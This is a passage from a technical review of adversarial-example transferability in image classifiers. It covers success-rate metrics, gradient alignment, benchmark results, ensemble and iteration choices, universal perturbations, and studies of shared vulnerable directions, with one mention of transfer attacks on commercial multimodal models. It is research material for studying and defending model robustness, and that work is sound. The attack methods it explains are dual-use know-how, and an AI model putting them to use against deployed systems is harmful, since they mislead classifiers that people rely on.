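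Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny prefers the conditional rate because the joint rate mixes transfer with the accuracy of the two models and the strength of the attack. The conditional rate is the right choice for testing whether two models share a weakness, but an attacker who wants as many errors as possible would care more about the other two rates. The conditional rate can also be misleading when the attack is weak. A weak attack succeeds mainly on images that were already close to the source's boundary, and these may be close to the target's boundary too, so its conditional rate can be high for reasons that have little to do with the perturbation.

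If a test includes inputs that the target already misclassifies, the error rate can hide how little an attack does. In the benchmark, VGG-16's error ranged from 36.5% to 95.3% under gradient-based attacks crafted on ResNet-50. Under the same attacks, the adversarially trained network's error stayed between 39.7% and 49.7%. Most of the first 40 points are probably errors that the network also makes on clean images, since attacks of such different strength barely changed its error rate.

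Counting changed labels causes a different problem, because a change from one wrong label to another, or from a wrong label to the right one, counts as a success. *Universal adversarial perturbations* used this method, as does *STROKE* (2026), which tests attacks that cover about 2% of an image.

Strict filtering avoids these problems but makes transfer harder than it would be on ordinary photographs, because the images that remain tend to be far from every boundary. *Measuring the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2019) used 496 images that five classifiers all labelled correctly with at least 98% confidence. It also measured transfer only after rounding pixel values to whole numbers, as common image files require. Rounding can undo a perturbation that barely crosses the boundary. Wang and colleagues recommend saving every perturbed image in a standard format before testing it, because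 several studies have skipped this step.

### Gradient alignment

A success rate gives one number for each pair of models and doesn't explain it. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived an estimate of how much damage a borrowed perturbation should do. Let g_s and g_t be the gradients of the source's and the target's loss at an input x. An attacker with an l2 budget of ε who can see only the source moves x by ε in the direction of g_s:

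δ = ε · g_s / ‖g_s‖.

If the target's loss is close to linear over that distance, it rises by

g_t · δ = ε · ‖g_t‖ · cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. An attacker with full access to the target would move along g_t instead and raise the loss by ε · ‖g_t‖. The cosine is therefore the fraction of the full-access damage that survives the transfer.

Their account uses three quantities, the first two of which come from this formula. The first is the alignment of the gradients, cos θ, which is the same in both directions of transfer. The second is the size of the target's gradient, which depends only on the target and can make transfer stronger in one direction than the other. The third is the variability of the source's loss, meaning how much the loss at x would change if the source were retrained on a fresh sample of the same kind of data. A search on a highly variable source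 may climb to a peak in the loss that exists only because of that source's particular training set, and the target is unlikely to have the same peak.

Two linear classifiers illustrate the effect of alignment. Each computes a score w · x + b and changes its label when the score falls below zero. Both weight vectors have length 1, the cosine between them is 0.3, and both classifiers give the input x a score of 1.

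- A step of length 1 against the source's weights brings the source's score to zero. It lowers the target's score by only 0.3, to 0.7, so a perturbation that just fools the source doesn't transfer.
- A longer step in the same direction reaches the target's boundary at a length of 1/0.3, or about 3.3.
- A random direction in 10,000 dimensions, with its typical cosine of about 0.01, needs a step about 100 long.

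The source's weights are therefore about thirty times as useful as a random guess, even though they point 73 degrees away from the target's. A larger target gradient shortens the step. If the target's weights were twice as long and its score at x were still 1, the step would shrink from 3.3 to about 1.7.

Demontis and colleagues tested their account on handwritten 8s and 9s. They trained the source and target models on separate sets of 5,900 images, using several learning methods, and made a simple and a complex version of each model. The simple versions had stronger regularization, which usually means a penalty on large weights. For each method they could attack directly, the complex version had larger gradients and was easier to fool. Attacks built on the simple versions transferred better on average, even when those versions were trained on only a fifth of the source training data. When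 the source and target gradients were better aligned, the ratio of error from transferred attacks to error from attacks with full access to the target was also higher.

The main findings held for software that detects malicious Android apps. Each input was a list of 5,000 yes-or-no features, and the attacker could add up to 30 features to an app but not remove any. Random forests, which combine many decision trees, were easy to fool on digits but much harder to fool on malware. One tree classified an image as an 8 if a certain pixel was brighter than 0.002, and the attack fooled it by raising that pixel from 0 to 0.028. An l2 attack changes nearly every pixel a little, so it is likely to cross a threshold of this kind in most trees. The malware attack changed only a few features. Whether many models share a weakness can therefore depend on which changes the attack is allowed to make.

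Later results fit the claim about simple sources. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability through Block Stretch and Shrink* (2025) compared five source networks and found that perturbations from deeper or more complex networks do not always transfer better. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny limited how fast a network's output can change with its input. This made each network harder to fool, but perturbations that did fool one transferred more often to the others. Making several evaluators smoother in this way may reduce how often each errs but increase the overlap among their remaining errors.

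Liu and colleagues found that the cosines between the gradients of their five ImageNet networks were all close to 0. They concluded that Goodfellow's explanation, in which perturbations line up with similar weights, fails at this scale. But even a cosine that small may be enough for a perturbation to transfer. If a typical minimal perturbation has length 50 and the attacker's has length 8,900, crossing a flat boundary requires a cosine of only 50/8,900, or about 0.006. That is roughly twice the typical cosine of a random direction in 150,528 dimensions, and it would look like zero in most tables. Their one-step attack, which moves along the source's first gradient, still fooled the other networks on 75% to 93% of images. The calculation is rough because real boundaries curve, but it resolves most of the seeming conflict between the small cosines and Goodfellow's explanation. Liu and colleagues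 also found that the networks' boundaries around one image lay close together, which later researchers measured more fully.

### Which pairs and which gains hold up in 2026

Wang and colleagues tested the attacks in their review under fixed conditions, usually with ResNet-50 as the source. They fitted a separate perturbation to each of 1,000 images, with an l-infinity budget of 16. This selection shows the untargeted error on the seven other standard networks, of which the first three are convolutional and the rest are vision transformers.

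| Attack | VGG-16 | MobileNet-v2 | Inception-v3 | Visformer | Swin | PiT | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 54.6% | 48.2% | 32.8% | 18.7% | 19.4% | 14.1% | 11.9% |
| MI-FGSM | 57.9% | 53.4% | 37.4% | 26.2% | 28.1% | 22.5% | 14.5% |
| VMI-FGSM | 70.8% | 66.9% | 57.3% | 54.5% | 53.5% | 47.0% | 31.9% |
| MEF | 95.3% | 94.1% | 91.4% | 88.7% | 88.3% | 80.8% | 68.4% |
| OPS | 98.8% | 98.6% | 98.7% | 97.1% | 96.3% | 95.3% | 90.6% |

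With simple attacks, perturbations made for ResNet-50 transfer far better to other convolutional networks than to transformers. *STROKE* found the same ordering with small occlusions. With the strongest attack, the gap between VGG-16 and ViT shrinks from 43 percentage points to 8. Much of the apparent difference between the two families therefore arose because the older, simpler attacks seldom found the weaknesses that the transformers share with ResNet-50.

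How well an attack transfers depends on more than the target's similarity to the source. Wang and colleagues also ran ten attacks designed for transformers, with ViT as the source. All ten caused more error on VGG-16, a convolutional network, than on PiT, a transformer like ViT. Some of that difference may come from errors VGG-16 makes on clean images. The rest is consistent with the idea that some targets are easier to fool whatever the source.

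Many reported improvements disappear under these conditions. VMI-FGSM, an older method that uses gradients from around the current image, averaged 52.7% error over all thirteen targets, which include the source model and five defended systems. Two later methods, AI-FGTM and AdaMSI-FGM, averaged 36.3% and 39.9%. AI-FGTM scored below MI-FGSM, which only adds momentum to the iterated attack and averaged 38.3%. Several attacks that transform the image during the search also failed to beat an earlier attack of the same type. Wang and colleagues blame weak comparisons, in which researchers left out the strongest earlier method or tested against a different class of attack.

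The large gains remain. MEF, which looks for perturbations that keep working when the image changes slightly, averaged 77.5%, and OPS averaged 91.2%. DRA, which retrains the source model before attacking it, averaged 86.4%. However, strong untargeted attacks can be weak when the attacker needs a particular label. BFA's average fell from 71.6% to 4.3%, and ILPD's from 63.3% to 1.6%.

Average success rates from different papers are hard to compare. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) reports an average of 89.9% for attacks transferred from ResNet-50, against 83.4% for its best rival, P2FA. Wang and colleagues' average for P2FA was 69.3%, in part because theirs includes defended systems. P2FA also trailed OPS by about 22 points in their benchmark, so a lead over P2FA doesn't show that a method is the best available. *Latent Transfer Attack* found its largest gains on transformers and attributes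 them to searching in the compressed representation of an image-generating model, which favours smooth, coherent changes over fine noise.

Attacks also differ in how much computation they use, which is easy to miss when comparing them. Many of the strongest attacks average the gradient over several altered copies of the image at every step, and a method that uses more copies may perform better for that reason alone. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability through Block Stretch and Shrink* controlled for this by giving every image-transforming attack 21 copies. Results also depend on the target's weights. Wang and colleagues note that the newer public weights for ResNet networks, trained with more heavily altered images, are more robust than the old ones. An attack can therefore seem to get worse when only the target's training has changed.

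Attempts to improve transfer can also produce universal perturbations unintentionally. Gu and colleagues describe a 2020 attack that trains a small module to reshape the source model's gradients into perturbations that transfer better. When the module trained on many images, its perturbations converged on a single pattern that no longer depended on the image.

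## Experiments on how the search is run

An attacker chooses how many steps, inputs and source models to use in a search. Each choice affects whether the search finds a systematic weakness or an idiosyncratic one.

### A model with shared and private components

A simple model illustrates why using more inputs or more source models might help. Its numbers don't come from any real network.

Suppose every gradient is the sum of a shared component s of length 1 and a private component of length 3. The private components are perpendicular to s and to one another, which is very nearly true of independent random directions in a high-dimensional space. The shared component s is a weakness common to the inputs if the gradients come from one model at many inputs, or common to the models if they come from many models at one input.

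When the attacker averages n gradients, the shared component keeps its length of 1. The private components add up to a length of 3√n, so their average has length 3/√n. The cosine between the averaged gradient and s is therefore

1/√(1 + 9/n).

The same reasoning gives the averaged gradient's cosine with the full gradient of one of its sources, and with that of a new model outside the search:

| Gradients averaged | Cosine with s | Cosine with a source's gradient | Cosine with a new model's gradient |
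|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 9 | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 0.96 | 0.33 | 0.30 |

If the loss is close to linear, each of the last two cosines is the perturbation's damage as a fraction of the damage possible with full access to the model. Averaging 100 gradients cuts the damage to each source model by two thirds and triples the damage to a new model. The values in the last column can't exceed 0.32 because the new model has a private component that the attacker never sees.

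The result depends on the private components being independent. If each pair has a cosine of ρ instead of zero, the averaged gradient's cosine with s never exceeds 1/√(1 + 9ρ), which is 0.73 when ρ is 0.1, however many gradients the attacker uses. Averaging cannot remove a weakness that the attacker's sources share but the target lacks. The model also assumes that every gradient, including the target's, contains s with the same sign, and that the attacker takes a single step, whereas most attacks take many.

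### The number of steps

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, compared one-step and iterated attacks on four separately trained ImageNet networks of the Inception family. Two of the networks differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their training images. The perturbation budget was 16 in the l-infinity norm, and the iterated attack took 20 steps.

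On the first of these twins, the one-step attack caused 65% error and the iterated attack 78%. Of the perturbations that fooled it, 56% of the one-step ones and 46% of the iterated ones also fooled the second twin. The transfer rates to a network of a newer Inception design were 47% and 33%. An iterated attack aimed at the class to which the first twin assigned the lowest probability fooled that twin almost every time, but only 13% of its perturbations fooled the second. Kurakin and colleagues suggested that iterated attacks overfit the source network's weights, but they did not test this.

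The gap between the two attacks depends on how errors are counted. The plain error rates on the second twin were nearly equal, at 52% for the one-step attack and 51% for the iterated one, because the iterated attack fooled the source network more often to begin with. A stricter test counts an error only if the true class drops out of the network's top five guesses, and by that test the rates were 28% and 17%.

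*Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2022) offers a mathematical reason for overfitting. Iteration favours the directions in which the source's loss curves most sharply. Suppose that the loss has second derivative λ along some direction, and that the attacker takes m steps, each of them α times the current gradient. Compared with a single step of mα times the first gradient, the iterated attack moves farther along that direction by a factor of

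((1 + αλ)^m − 1)/(mαλ).

For αλ = 0.1 and m = 20, the factor is about 2.9, compared with 1 for a direction without curvature. This calculation leaves out the sign function and the budget. It explains poor transfer only if the directions of sharpest curvature in the loss differ more between models than the gradients do, which is plausible, but the calculation doesn't show it.

Later researchers kept the iteration and changed what goes into each step. Momentum adds a fading sum of the earlier gradients to the current one, which steadies the direction of the search. Random input transformation resizes the image by a random amount and pads it before each gradient calculation, so the perturbation can't depend on exact pixel positions. The 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues allows a comparison under the same conditions, with ResNet-50 as the source and ten steps for the iterated attacks:

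| Attack | Error on ResNet-50 | Average error on four vision transformers |
|---|---|---|
| One step | 49.2% | 16.0% |
| Plain iterated | 99.6% | 12.3% |
| With momentum | 99.9% | 22.8% |
| With momentum and random resizing | 98.7% | 40.5% |

The plain iterated attack did worse than the one-step attack on all seven of the other standard networks, so Kurakin and colleagues' finding holds for newer targets. Adding momentum was enough to reverse this result. Gu and colleagues note that transforming the image more often raises transfer the most while reducing success on the source model relatively little.

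The illustrative model suggests why resizing helps more than momentum. Momentum can average out only what changes between steps. Successive steps use the same network and nearly the same image, so the private components of their gradients are probably very similar. Randomly resizing the image makes these components vary more, so more of them can average out.

Targeted attacks gave a stronger reason to run long searches. Until about 2020, researchers usually stopped them after 20 steps or fewer. Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020), in *On Success and Simplicity*, ran them for 300, combining momentum, random resizing and smoothed gradients that imitate small shifts of the image. With ResNet-50 as the source and a budget of 16, these are the shares of images to which the network DenseNet-121 gave the chosen label:

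| Loss | 20 steps | 100 steps | 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 26.9% | 39.4% | 42.6% |
| Logit | 29.3% | 63.3% | 72.5% |

Cross-entropy is the usual training loss. Its gradient with respect to the target class's score has size 1 − p, where p is the probability that the source network gives to that class. When p is close to 1, this gradient almost vanishes and the search stalls. The logit loss is the raw score of the target class, before the network converts scores to probabilities, so the corresponding gradient always has size 1. The search therefore keeps raising the target class's score long after the source predicts that class, and this seems to make other networks predict it too.

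More steps did not always help. With VGG-16 as the source and cross-entropy as the loss, success on ResNet-50 was 0.7% after 20 steps and 0.6% after 300. With the logit loss, it rose from 3.3% to 11.2%. When Zhao and colleagues tested the additions separately, random resizing produced substantial targeted transfer, while momentum and smoothing each made little difference. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, where every targeted attack had 300 steps, an attack called SU produced the chosen label for 100% of images on the source model but only 6.2% on VGG-16. L2T, which varies its transformations much more, was far more successful on VGG-16.

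The number of steps can change which method looks best. In tests by Zhao and colleagues with several source models, a loss called Po+Trip scored higher than cross-entropy after 20 steps (56.8% to 51.6%) but lower after 100 steps (84.4% to 87.7%).

Recent work still finds that plain iteration overfits. *Rethinking Audio-Visual Adversarial Vulnerability from Temporal and Modality Perspectives* (2025) tested models that take both sound and video. Transfer fell as the plain attack took more steps. Momentum reduced this drop, but transfer still fell in sufficiently long runs. In *Learning with Bilevel-Minimax Optimization for Efficient and Reliable Transfer Attacks* (2026), raising the plain attack to 40 steps also lowered transfer, while a more elaborate search with a comparable amount of computation raised it.

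For targeted attacks with better search methods, the gains from more steps seem to level off after about 300. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) measured average success on six commercial models that take images and text: 69.5% after 100 steps, 85.5% after 300, 82.5% after 400 and 84.5% after 500. The test used 100 image pairs per model, so the one-point difference between 300 and 500 steps means little. The 16-point gain from 100 to 300 steps is much less likely to be due to chance, especially since success rose on all six models.

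### The number of inputs

A search for a universal perturbation can overfit the images it uses, just as a search on one model can overfit that model. The number of images needed depends heavily on the method. With 500 images, the original algorithm of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found a perturbation that fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30% of unseen images. With 10,000 images, it reached about 80%. The smaller set had no images from at least half of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so the perturbation must exploit something that different classes have in common.

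Kamath, Deshpande and Subrahmanyam (2020), in *Universalization of any adversarial attack using very few test examples*, extract a common direction without any repeated correction:

1. Compute a separate perturbation for each of n images, using any standard attack.
2. Scale every perturbation to length 1 and stack them as the rows of a matrix.
3. Take the matrix's top right singular vector v, which is the unit vector with the largest total squared cosine with the rows.

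Because the cosines are squared, two perturbations that point in opposite directions both count towards v, whereas in a plain average they would cancel. The method can therefore find a shared direction even if the shared component's sign differs between images.

Kamath and colleagues proved a guarantee about how many images this takes. Let λ be the average squared cosine between the best direction and the perturbations for all possible images. Suppose that the second-best direction, at right angles to the first, falls short of λ by at least a fraction γ. For any accuracy ε smaller than γ, a number of images proportional to

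(1/λ) · log(d) / ε²

is then enough, with constant probability, for v to lie within a distance of ε/γ from the best direction. The number of pixels matters only through log(d). Going from CIFAR-10 images, with 3,072 numbers each, to ImageNet images, with 150,528, raises the requirement by only about half if λ and γ stay the same. The theorem leaves the constant of proportionality open, so it doesn't predict a particular number of images. It also gives no guarantee when γ is close to zero, because several directions are then about equally good and a fresh sample may produce a different one.

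In practice, 64 images did as well as 128 or 1,024. In the illustrative model, too, more images can add little, because averaging 64 gradients already gives a cosine similarity of 0.94 with s.

A second theorem concerns the fooling rate, and it is useful only if the shared direction is very dominant. It assumes that the boundary near each image is flat or curves in a favourable way. For any δ between 0 and 1, the attacker can then use v at 1/δ times the length of the longest single-image perturbation and lose at most (1 − λ)/(1 − δ²) of the original attack's fooling rate. If λ is 0.9, a perturbation twice as long loses at most 13 percentage points. If λ is 0.1, as in the illustrative model, the bound on the loss is at least 90 points, so the theorem guarantees almost nothing. The proof also lets the sign of v depend on the image, so it establishes a universal direction but not a universal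 vector.

The fooling rates were modest. Perturbations whose length was 4% of the average image's fooled VGG-16 on 10% to 12% of images, and those at 14% fooled it on 31% to 37%. The original algorithm did no better when Kamath and colleagues gave it the same 64 images, with fooling rates of 11% and 36% at these two sizes.

The original algorithm, however, improves much more with extra data. On VGG-19 with an l-infinity budget of 10, Khrulkov and Oseledets measured a fooling rate of 14% for it with 64 images, while Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues got 77.8% with 10,000. Extra images only make the singular-vector method's estimate of v more precise. The original algorithm corrects its perturbation as it goes, so it probably finds weaknesses that the perturbations for clean images don't reveal.

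Other searches need no photographs. Zhao and colleagues ran their targeted attack on a uniform grey image and added the perturbation to 1,000 real photographs. VGG-16 gave the target label to 65.9% of the photographs when the attack used the logit loss and 20.1% when it used cross-entropy, averaged over all 1,000 target classes. With the logit loss, the rate was 22.8% for ResNet-50 and 4.7% for Inception-v3. A grey image has no content to build on, so the perturbation has to supply all the evidence for the target label. For VGG-16 at least, that evidence often outweighs the content of the photograph.

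### The number of source models

Liu and colleagues introduced the ensemble attack, in which the attacker searches for one perturbation that fools several source models at once, usually by averaging their outputs or losses. *Enhancing Resilience of Deep Learning Networks by Means of Transferable Adversaries* (2020) found that multi-step perturbations transferred rather easily when the search ran on several models, which qualifies the early result that they transfer poorly.

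Wang and colleagues compared ensemble methods using ResNet-50, VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3 as sources. Their overall averages include those four networks, which makes every method look stronger. This table gives the average error on the four vision transformers alone, which played no part in the search:

| Search | Average error on four vision transformers |
|---|---|
| Momentum, ResNet-50 only | 22.8% |
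| Momentum, plain average of four networks | 54.4% |
| AdaEA | 54.1% |
| SVRE | 54.2% |
| SMER | 55.3% |
| CWA | 39.7% |
| MBA | 71.0% |

Adding three source models more than doubled the error. But AdaEA, SVRE and SMER, which adjust the models' weights or gradients during the search, gained almost nothing over plain averaging, and CWA did much worse. Wang and colleagues conclude that adaptive weighting beats equal weighting, but these figures don't support that. The clear improvement came from MBA, which adds variety to the sources by sampling many versions of a network from a distribution over its weights.

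An attacker can also get variety from a single model. OPS, which applies random transformations and noise but uses only ResNet-50, averaged 94.8% on the same four transformers. Gu and colleagues describe earlier work that uses rescaled copies of an image in place of additional models, because a network combined with a rescaling behaves like a slightly different network. Ghost Networks, which creates variants by randomly disabling parts of a network, averaged only 24.7%, which Wang and colleagues attribute to a lack of diversity among the variants.

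An attacker can also use different source models at different steps of the search. *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (2025), which used 20 models, distinguishes the number used in one step from the number used over the whole search. Raising the total from three to four, with the number per step unchanged, greatly improved transfer. The computation for each step depends on the number of models used in that step, so the attacker can add models to the search without increasing it.

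Using several source networks can help even when they are closely related. Zhao and colleagues replaced ResNet-50 with four ResNets of different depths, and the targeted success rate on DenseNet-121 rose from 75.9% to 99.4%. With the perturbation budget halved to 8, it rose from 44.5% to 92.6%. The four networks probably differ enough that many of their individual peculiarities cancel out.

Averaging over repeated passes through one network helps less. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) computed its attacks on a source network with random internal steps, averaging the gradient over several passes. Going from one pass to five improved transfer substantially, but going from five to ten added very little. If the private components were independent, the second increase would still have raised the cosine with s from 0.60 to 0.73. Correlated private components would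 explain the smaller gain. Every pass uses the same weights, so averaging removes the effects of the randomness but not the peculiarities of the network.

A perturbation can also fail on networks that weren't used to make it. In *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2025) proved an upper limit on how often this happens. The limit depends on how often the perturbation fails on the source models, how quickly it stops working when altered slightly, and how much the populations of source and target models differ. The usual statistical guarantees leave out the third factor because they assume that training and test cases come from the same population. Zheng and colleagues point out that a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer come from different populations, even if they were trained on the same images. Adding convolutional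 sources gives the attacker a better estimate of the weaknesses convolutional networks share, but transformers may lack some of them.

Targeted attacks in the benchmark show that an ensemble can add little in such a case. A plain average over the four convolutional networks produced the chosen label on about 99% of images at three of them and 40.4% at VGG-16, but on fewer than 1% at each of the four transformers. L2T did far better on all four transformers with ResNet-50 as its only source. The number of sources may also matter less on simpler tasks, since a 2025 experiment on CIFAR-10 found no clear difference between ensembles of different sizes.

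## Measurements of the shared vulnerable directions

The model with shared and private components assumes that every gradient contains the same direction s. Several groups have measured real networks to find out whether such directions exist, how many there are, and whether different images and models share them. The groups often call the vulnerable directions "low-dimensional", but they use the term for different measurements. Some looked for a few directions that fool a network on most images, while others counted the directions that fool it on a single image.

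A subspace is the set of all vectors formed by scaling and adding a few given directions. A vulnerable subspace has relatively few dimensions but contains most of the perturbations that work.

### Boundary normals at many images

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed the minimal perturbation r(x) for many images on CaffeNet, scaled each one to length 1, and made these vectors the columns of a matrix, so that each column is the boundary normal near one image. The singular values of the matrix measure how much the normals align. For n images, the squared singular values add up to n, and the sum of the k largest squares, divided by n, is the average share of a normal's squared length that lies in the best-fitting k-dimensional subspace. If all the normals were parallel, as they are for a linear classifier with two classes, the first singular value would be √n and the others zero. If they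 were all perpendicular, every singular value would be 1.

The singular values of CaffeNet's matrix fell quickly, while those of a matrix with random columns fell slowly. The researchers then drew a random vector of norm 2,000 from the subspace spanned by the first 100 singular vectors. Adding it to images not used to build the matrix changed the label of 38% of them, compared with 10% for random noise and 85% for the universal perturbation.

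A rough calculation suggests that 38% is about as much as a random choice could achieve. Suppose that the normals lay entirely inside the 100-dimensional subspace and that the boundaries were flat. A random vector from the subspace would have a typical cosine of 1/√100, or 0.1, with any one normal, so a vector of length 2,000 would move an image about 200 units along that normal. About 50 units are enough to push a typical image across the boundary. But the vector would point away from the boundary half the time, so it could fool at most half of the images, and the expected rate is about 40%. The same calculation predicts almost no success for plain noise, which in fact fooled 10%, so it leaves something out, such as images that lie unusually close to a boundary. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues attribute the gap between 38% and 85% to their algorithm, which picks the best direction instead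 of a random one.

In this experiment, "low-dimensional" means few dimensions compared with the roughly 150,000 numbers in an image. A linear classifier with L classes has a normal wᵢ − wⱼ for each pair of classes, and these normals span at most L − 1 dimensions, so even a linear classifier for ImageNet's 1,000 classes could have a vulnerable subspace of 999 dimensions. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues note in their 2017 analysis that the normals of deep networks typically need more dimensions than there are classes. The first 100 directions matter a great deal, but they don't span the whole vulnerable subspace.

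### Perpendicular perturbations of a single image

Tramèr and colleagues asked how many mutually perpendicular perturbations could fool a network on the same input. They used MNIST digits with pixel values between 0 and 1 and an l2 budget of 5. For each input, they computed the gradient g of the source network's loss and built as many mutually perpendicular perturbations as possible whose cosine with g was at least some threshold a. They repeated this for several values of a and kept the set in which the most perturbations fooled the network.

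The largest possible number of such perturbations is 1/a², rounded down, or the number of input dimensions if that is smaller. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squares of g's cosines with perpendicular directions add up to at most 1. If k perpendicular directions each have a cosine of at least a with g, then k·a² is at most 1, so k is at most 1/a². This limit can be reached by rotating k perpendicular axes together until g points along their common diagonal. The cosine between g and each axis is then 1/√k, which is at least a when k is at most 1/a².

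These are the average numbers of perturbations that worked:

| Networks | Perpendicular perturbations that fooled the source | Of these, perturbations that fooled the target |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 44.28 | 24.87 |
| Convolutional | 15.18 | 2.24 |

The paper's summary describes a space of about 25 dimensions, but that figure applies only to fully connected networks. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (Johnson and Rim, 2026) cites this work as a sign that few directions matter to an attacker.

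A model with only one weakness can also produce a count of 25, so the count doesn't show that a network has 25 separate weaknesses. Suppose a linear scorer has weight vector w, an input lies at a distance of 1 from its boundary, and the budget is 5. A perturbation of length 5 crosses the boundary if its cosine with w is at least 1/5, and the formula then allows 25 perturbations that are perpendicular to one another. Each has a component along w that is a fifth of its length, and only that component affects the score, so all 25 would fail without it.

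For a nearly linear model, the count is the square of the ratio of the budget to the distance to the boundary. This explains why Tramèr and colleagues found more than 200 perturbations for the most vulnerable inputs, since a distance of 0.35 already gives 200. Another of their experiments fits the single-direction interpretation. They used a source network with smooth activation functions so that they could account for the curvature of its loss. The best perturbation lay almost exactly along the gradient, and the best one perpendicular to the gradient did not fool the network.

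They also drew random perturbations of length 5 from the space spanned by each set. These fooled the source 99% of the time and the target 89% with the fully connected networks, and 80% and 63% with the convolutional networks. These rates would be less surprising if the perturbations were mixtures with only positive weights. Every such mixture would succeed against the linear scorer, but only about 16% would with random signs.

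The fall from 15 perturbations to 2 probably overstates how much the convolutional networks differ from each other. Splitting the gradient into many perpendicular parts produces perturbations that barely cross the source's boundary, so a small difference in the target is enough to stop them from transferring. A single perturbation that used the whole budget along the gradient transferred between the convolutional networks 69% of the time, compared with 94% for the fully connected ones.

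The result also depends on the search method. Tramèr and colleagues also searched for perpendicular perturbations only within the region around an input where the network is exactly linear. They found an average of 2.58 on the fully connected source network, of which only 0.45 transferred. For malware, they used DREBIN, a collection of Android apps, and looked for separate groups of at most ten features that would each fool the network when changed. They found an average of 42 such groups per app, of which 22 transferred. The caution about linear models applies here too, because if a linear scorer has many similar weights, an attacker can fool it through many separate groups of features.

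### Distances between two models' boundaries

A more direct test of transfer is to measure how far apart two models' decision boundaries lie. Tramèr and colleagues started from a test input, moved in a straight line in steps of 0.05, and recorded where each model first changed its label. They moved towards an adversarial example, the nearest test input from another class, or a random point that the model labelled differently.

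In the adversarial direction, the decision boundary of a fully connected MNIST network lay an average of 1.64 from the input, and the boundary of a second such network lay an average of 0.32 from the first. A perturbation that overshoots the first network's boundary by about a fifth should therefore fool the second on a typical input, and a budget of 5 is far more than this requires. This fits the early result of Szegedy and colleagues, whose minimal perturbations transferred much better after a modest increase in size. Even when the target network had undergone adversarial training, the gap between the boundaries grew only to 0.63.

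The models' boundaries were also close together in directions unrelated to an attack. In the direction of the nearest input from another class, the logistic regression boundary lay about 4 units away, and the other models' boundaries were within 1 unit of it. The same pattern held for most pairs of models and on DREBIN. The main exception was the support vector machine. When it was the source model, its boundary in the adversarial direction lay much farther from the other models' boundaries. Tramèr and colleagues suspect the cause is how their version handles more than two classes.

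These distances suggest that perturbations can transfer between two models because their boundaries are similar all around the data, even if the models don't share a special set of flaws. An attacker chooses a direction in which both boundaries are near. However, the models were small and the tasks were simple. On ImageNet, Liu and colleagues found boundaries that lay close together around one image, which is much weaker evidence.

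### Directions in which the boundary curves

Normals give only a flat approximation of the boundary. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017) argued that the boundary's curvature explains more of the vulnerability to universal perturbations. They looked for directions of positive curvature, in which the boundary bends around the image.

A circle shows why this helps the attacker. Suppose the region with an image's label is a disc of radius 10, and the image lies 1 unit inside its edge. If the attacker moves the image at right angles to the normal at the nearest point on the edge, the image leaves the disc after √(10² − 9²), or about 4.4 units. It would never cross a flat boundary that way. The image leaves the disc in either direction along this line, so the sign of the perturbation doesn't matter. One fixed vector can then fool images that would need opposite signs if their boundaries were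 flat.

To find such directions, the researchers used the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how a surface bends. The surface here is the boundary between an image's label and the nearest other label. They proceeded as follows for LeNet, a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10:

1. For each of 100 training images, find the nearest point on the boundary.
2. Compute the Hessian there of the difference between the two classes' scores, keeping only directions that run along the boundary.
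3. Average the 100 matrices and take the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. These are the directions of greatest average curvature.

On 1,000 new images, the boundary was positively curved on average in random directions from this subspace, as long as the subspace had few enough dimensions. In most other directions it was nearly flat.

The researchers then drew random vectors from the subspace and added them to new images. The vectors were a fifth as long as the random noise needed to fool LeNet on most images, and they fooled it on nearly 85%. The original algorithm achieved a comparable rate but needed at least 2,000 images instead of 100. The 85% is not directly comparable with the 38% on CaffeNet, because the vector there was only a tenth as long as the noise needed. Random vectors from the subspace of normals were also tested on LeNet, so that comparison is fair, and they did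 clearly worse than the vectors from the curvature subspace.

Two vectors drawn from the curved subspace typically had a cosine below 0.1. This helps explain why the original algorithm produced nearly perpendicular perturbations when it processed the images in a different order, since they could all still come from one subspace.

The researchers also used principal angles to compare the curved subspaces of LeNet and Network-in-Network, another CIFAR-10 classifier. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. The second is the smallest angle between directions perpendicular to the first pair, and so on. The first few angles were very small, so the two networks shared their leading curved directions. On ImageNet, the researchers took a direction from CaffeNet's curved subspace and plotted VGG-16's boundary along it near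 several images. The boundary was positively curved in most of the plots.

In *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, a review of this research, Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020) point out that an image is easy to attack when the decision boundary is near, whatever the boundary's shape. In trained networks, the boundary also tends to be near in the directions where it is strongly curved.

### The directions a network classifies by

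Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, found that removing the few directions that can fool a network on most images would also remove much of what the network uses to classify.

They repeated the curvature calculation for each class, using the boundary between that class and all others. They then moved images along these directions and recorded the class scores. Along a positively curved direction for "frog", the frog score rose whether they added or subtracted the direction. One such direction looked like a pattern of diamond-shaped stripes, and the network classified an image of a deer as a frog when faint diamond stripes were added. Negatively curved directions moved images out of the class, and flat directions had almost no effect over a wide range. The score curves had nearly the same shape for different images and differed mainly in height.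 A direction like this can act as a universal perturbation because it adds evidence for a class almost independently of what else is in the picture.

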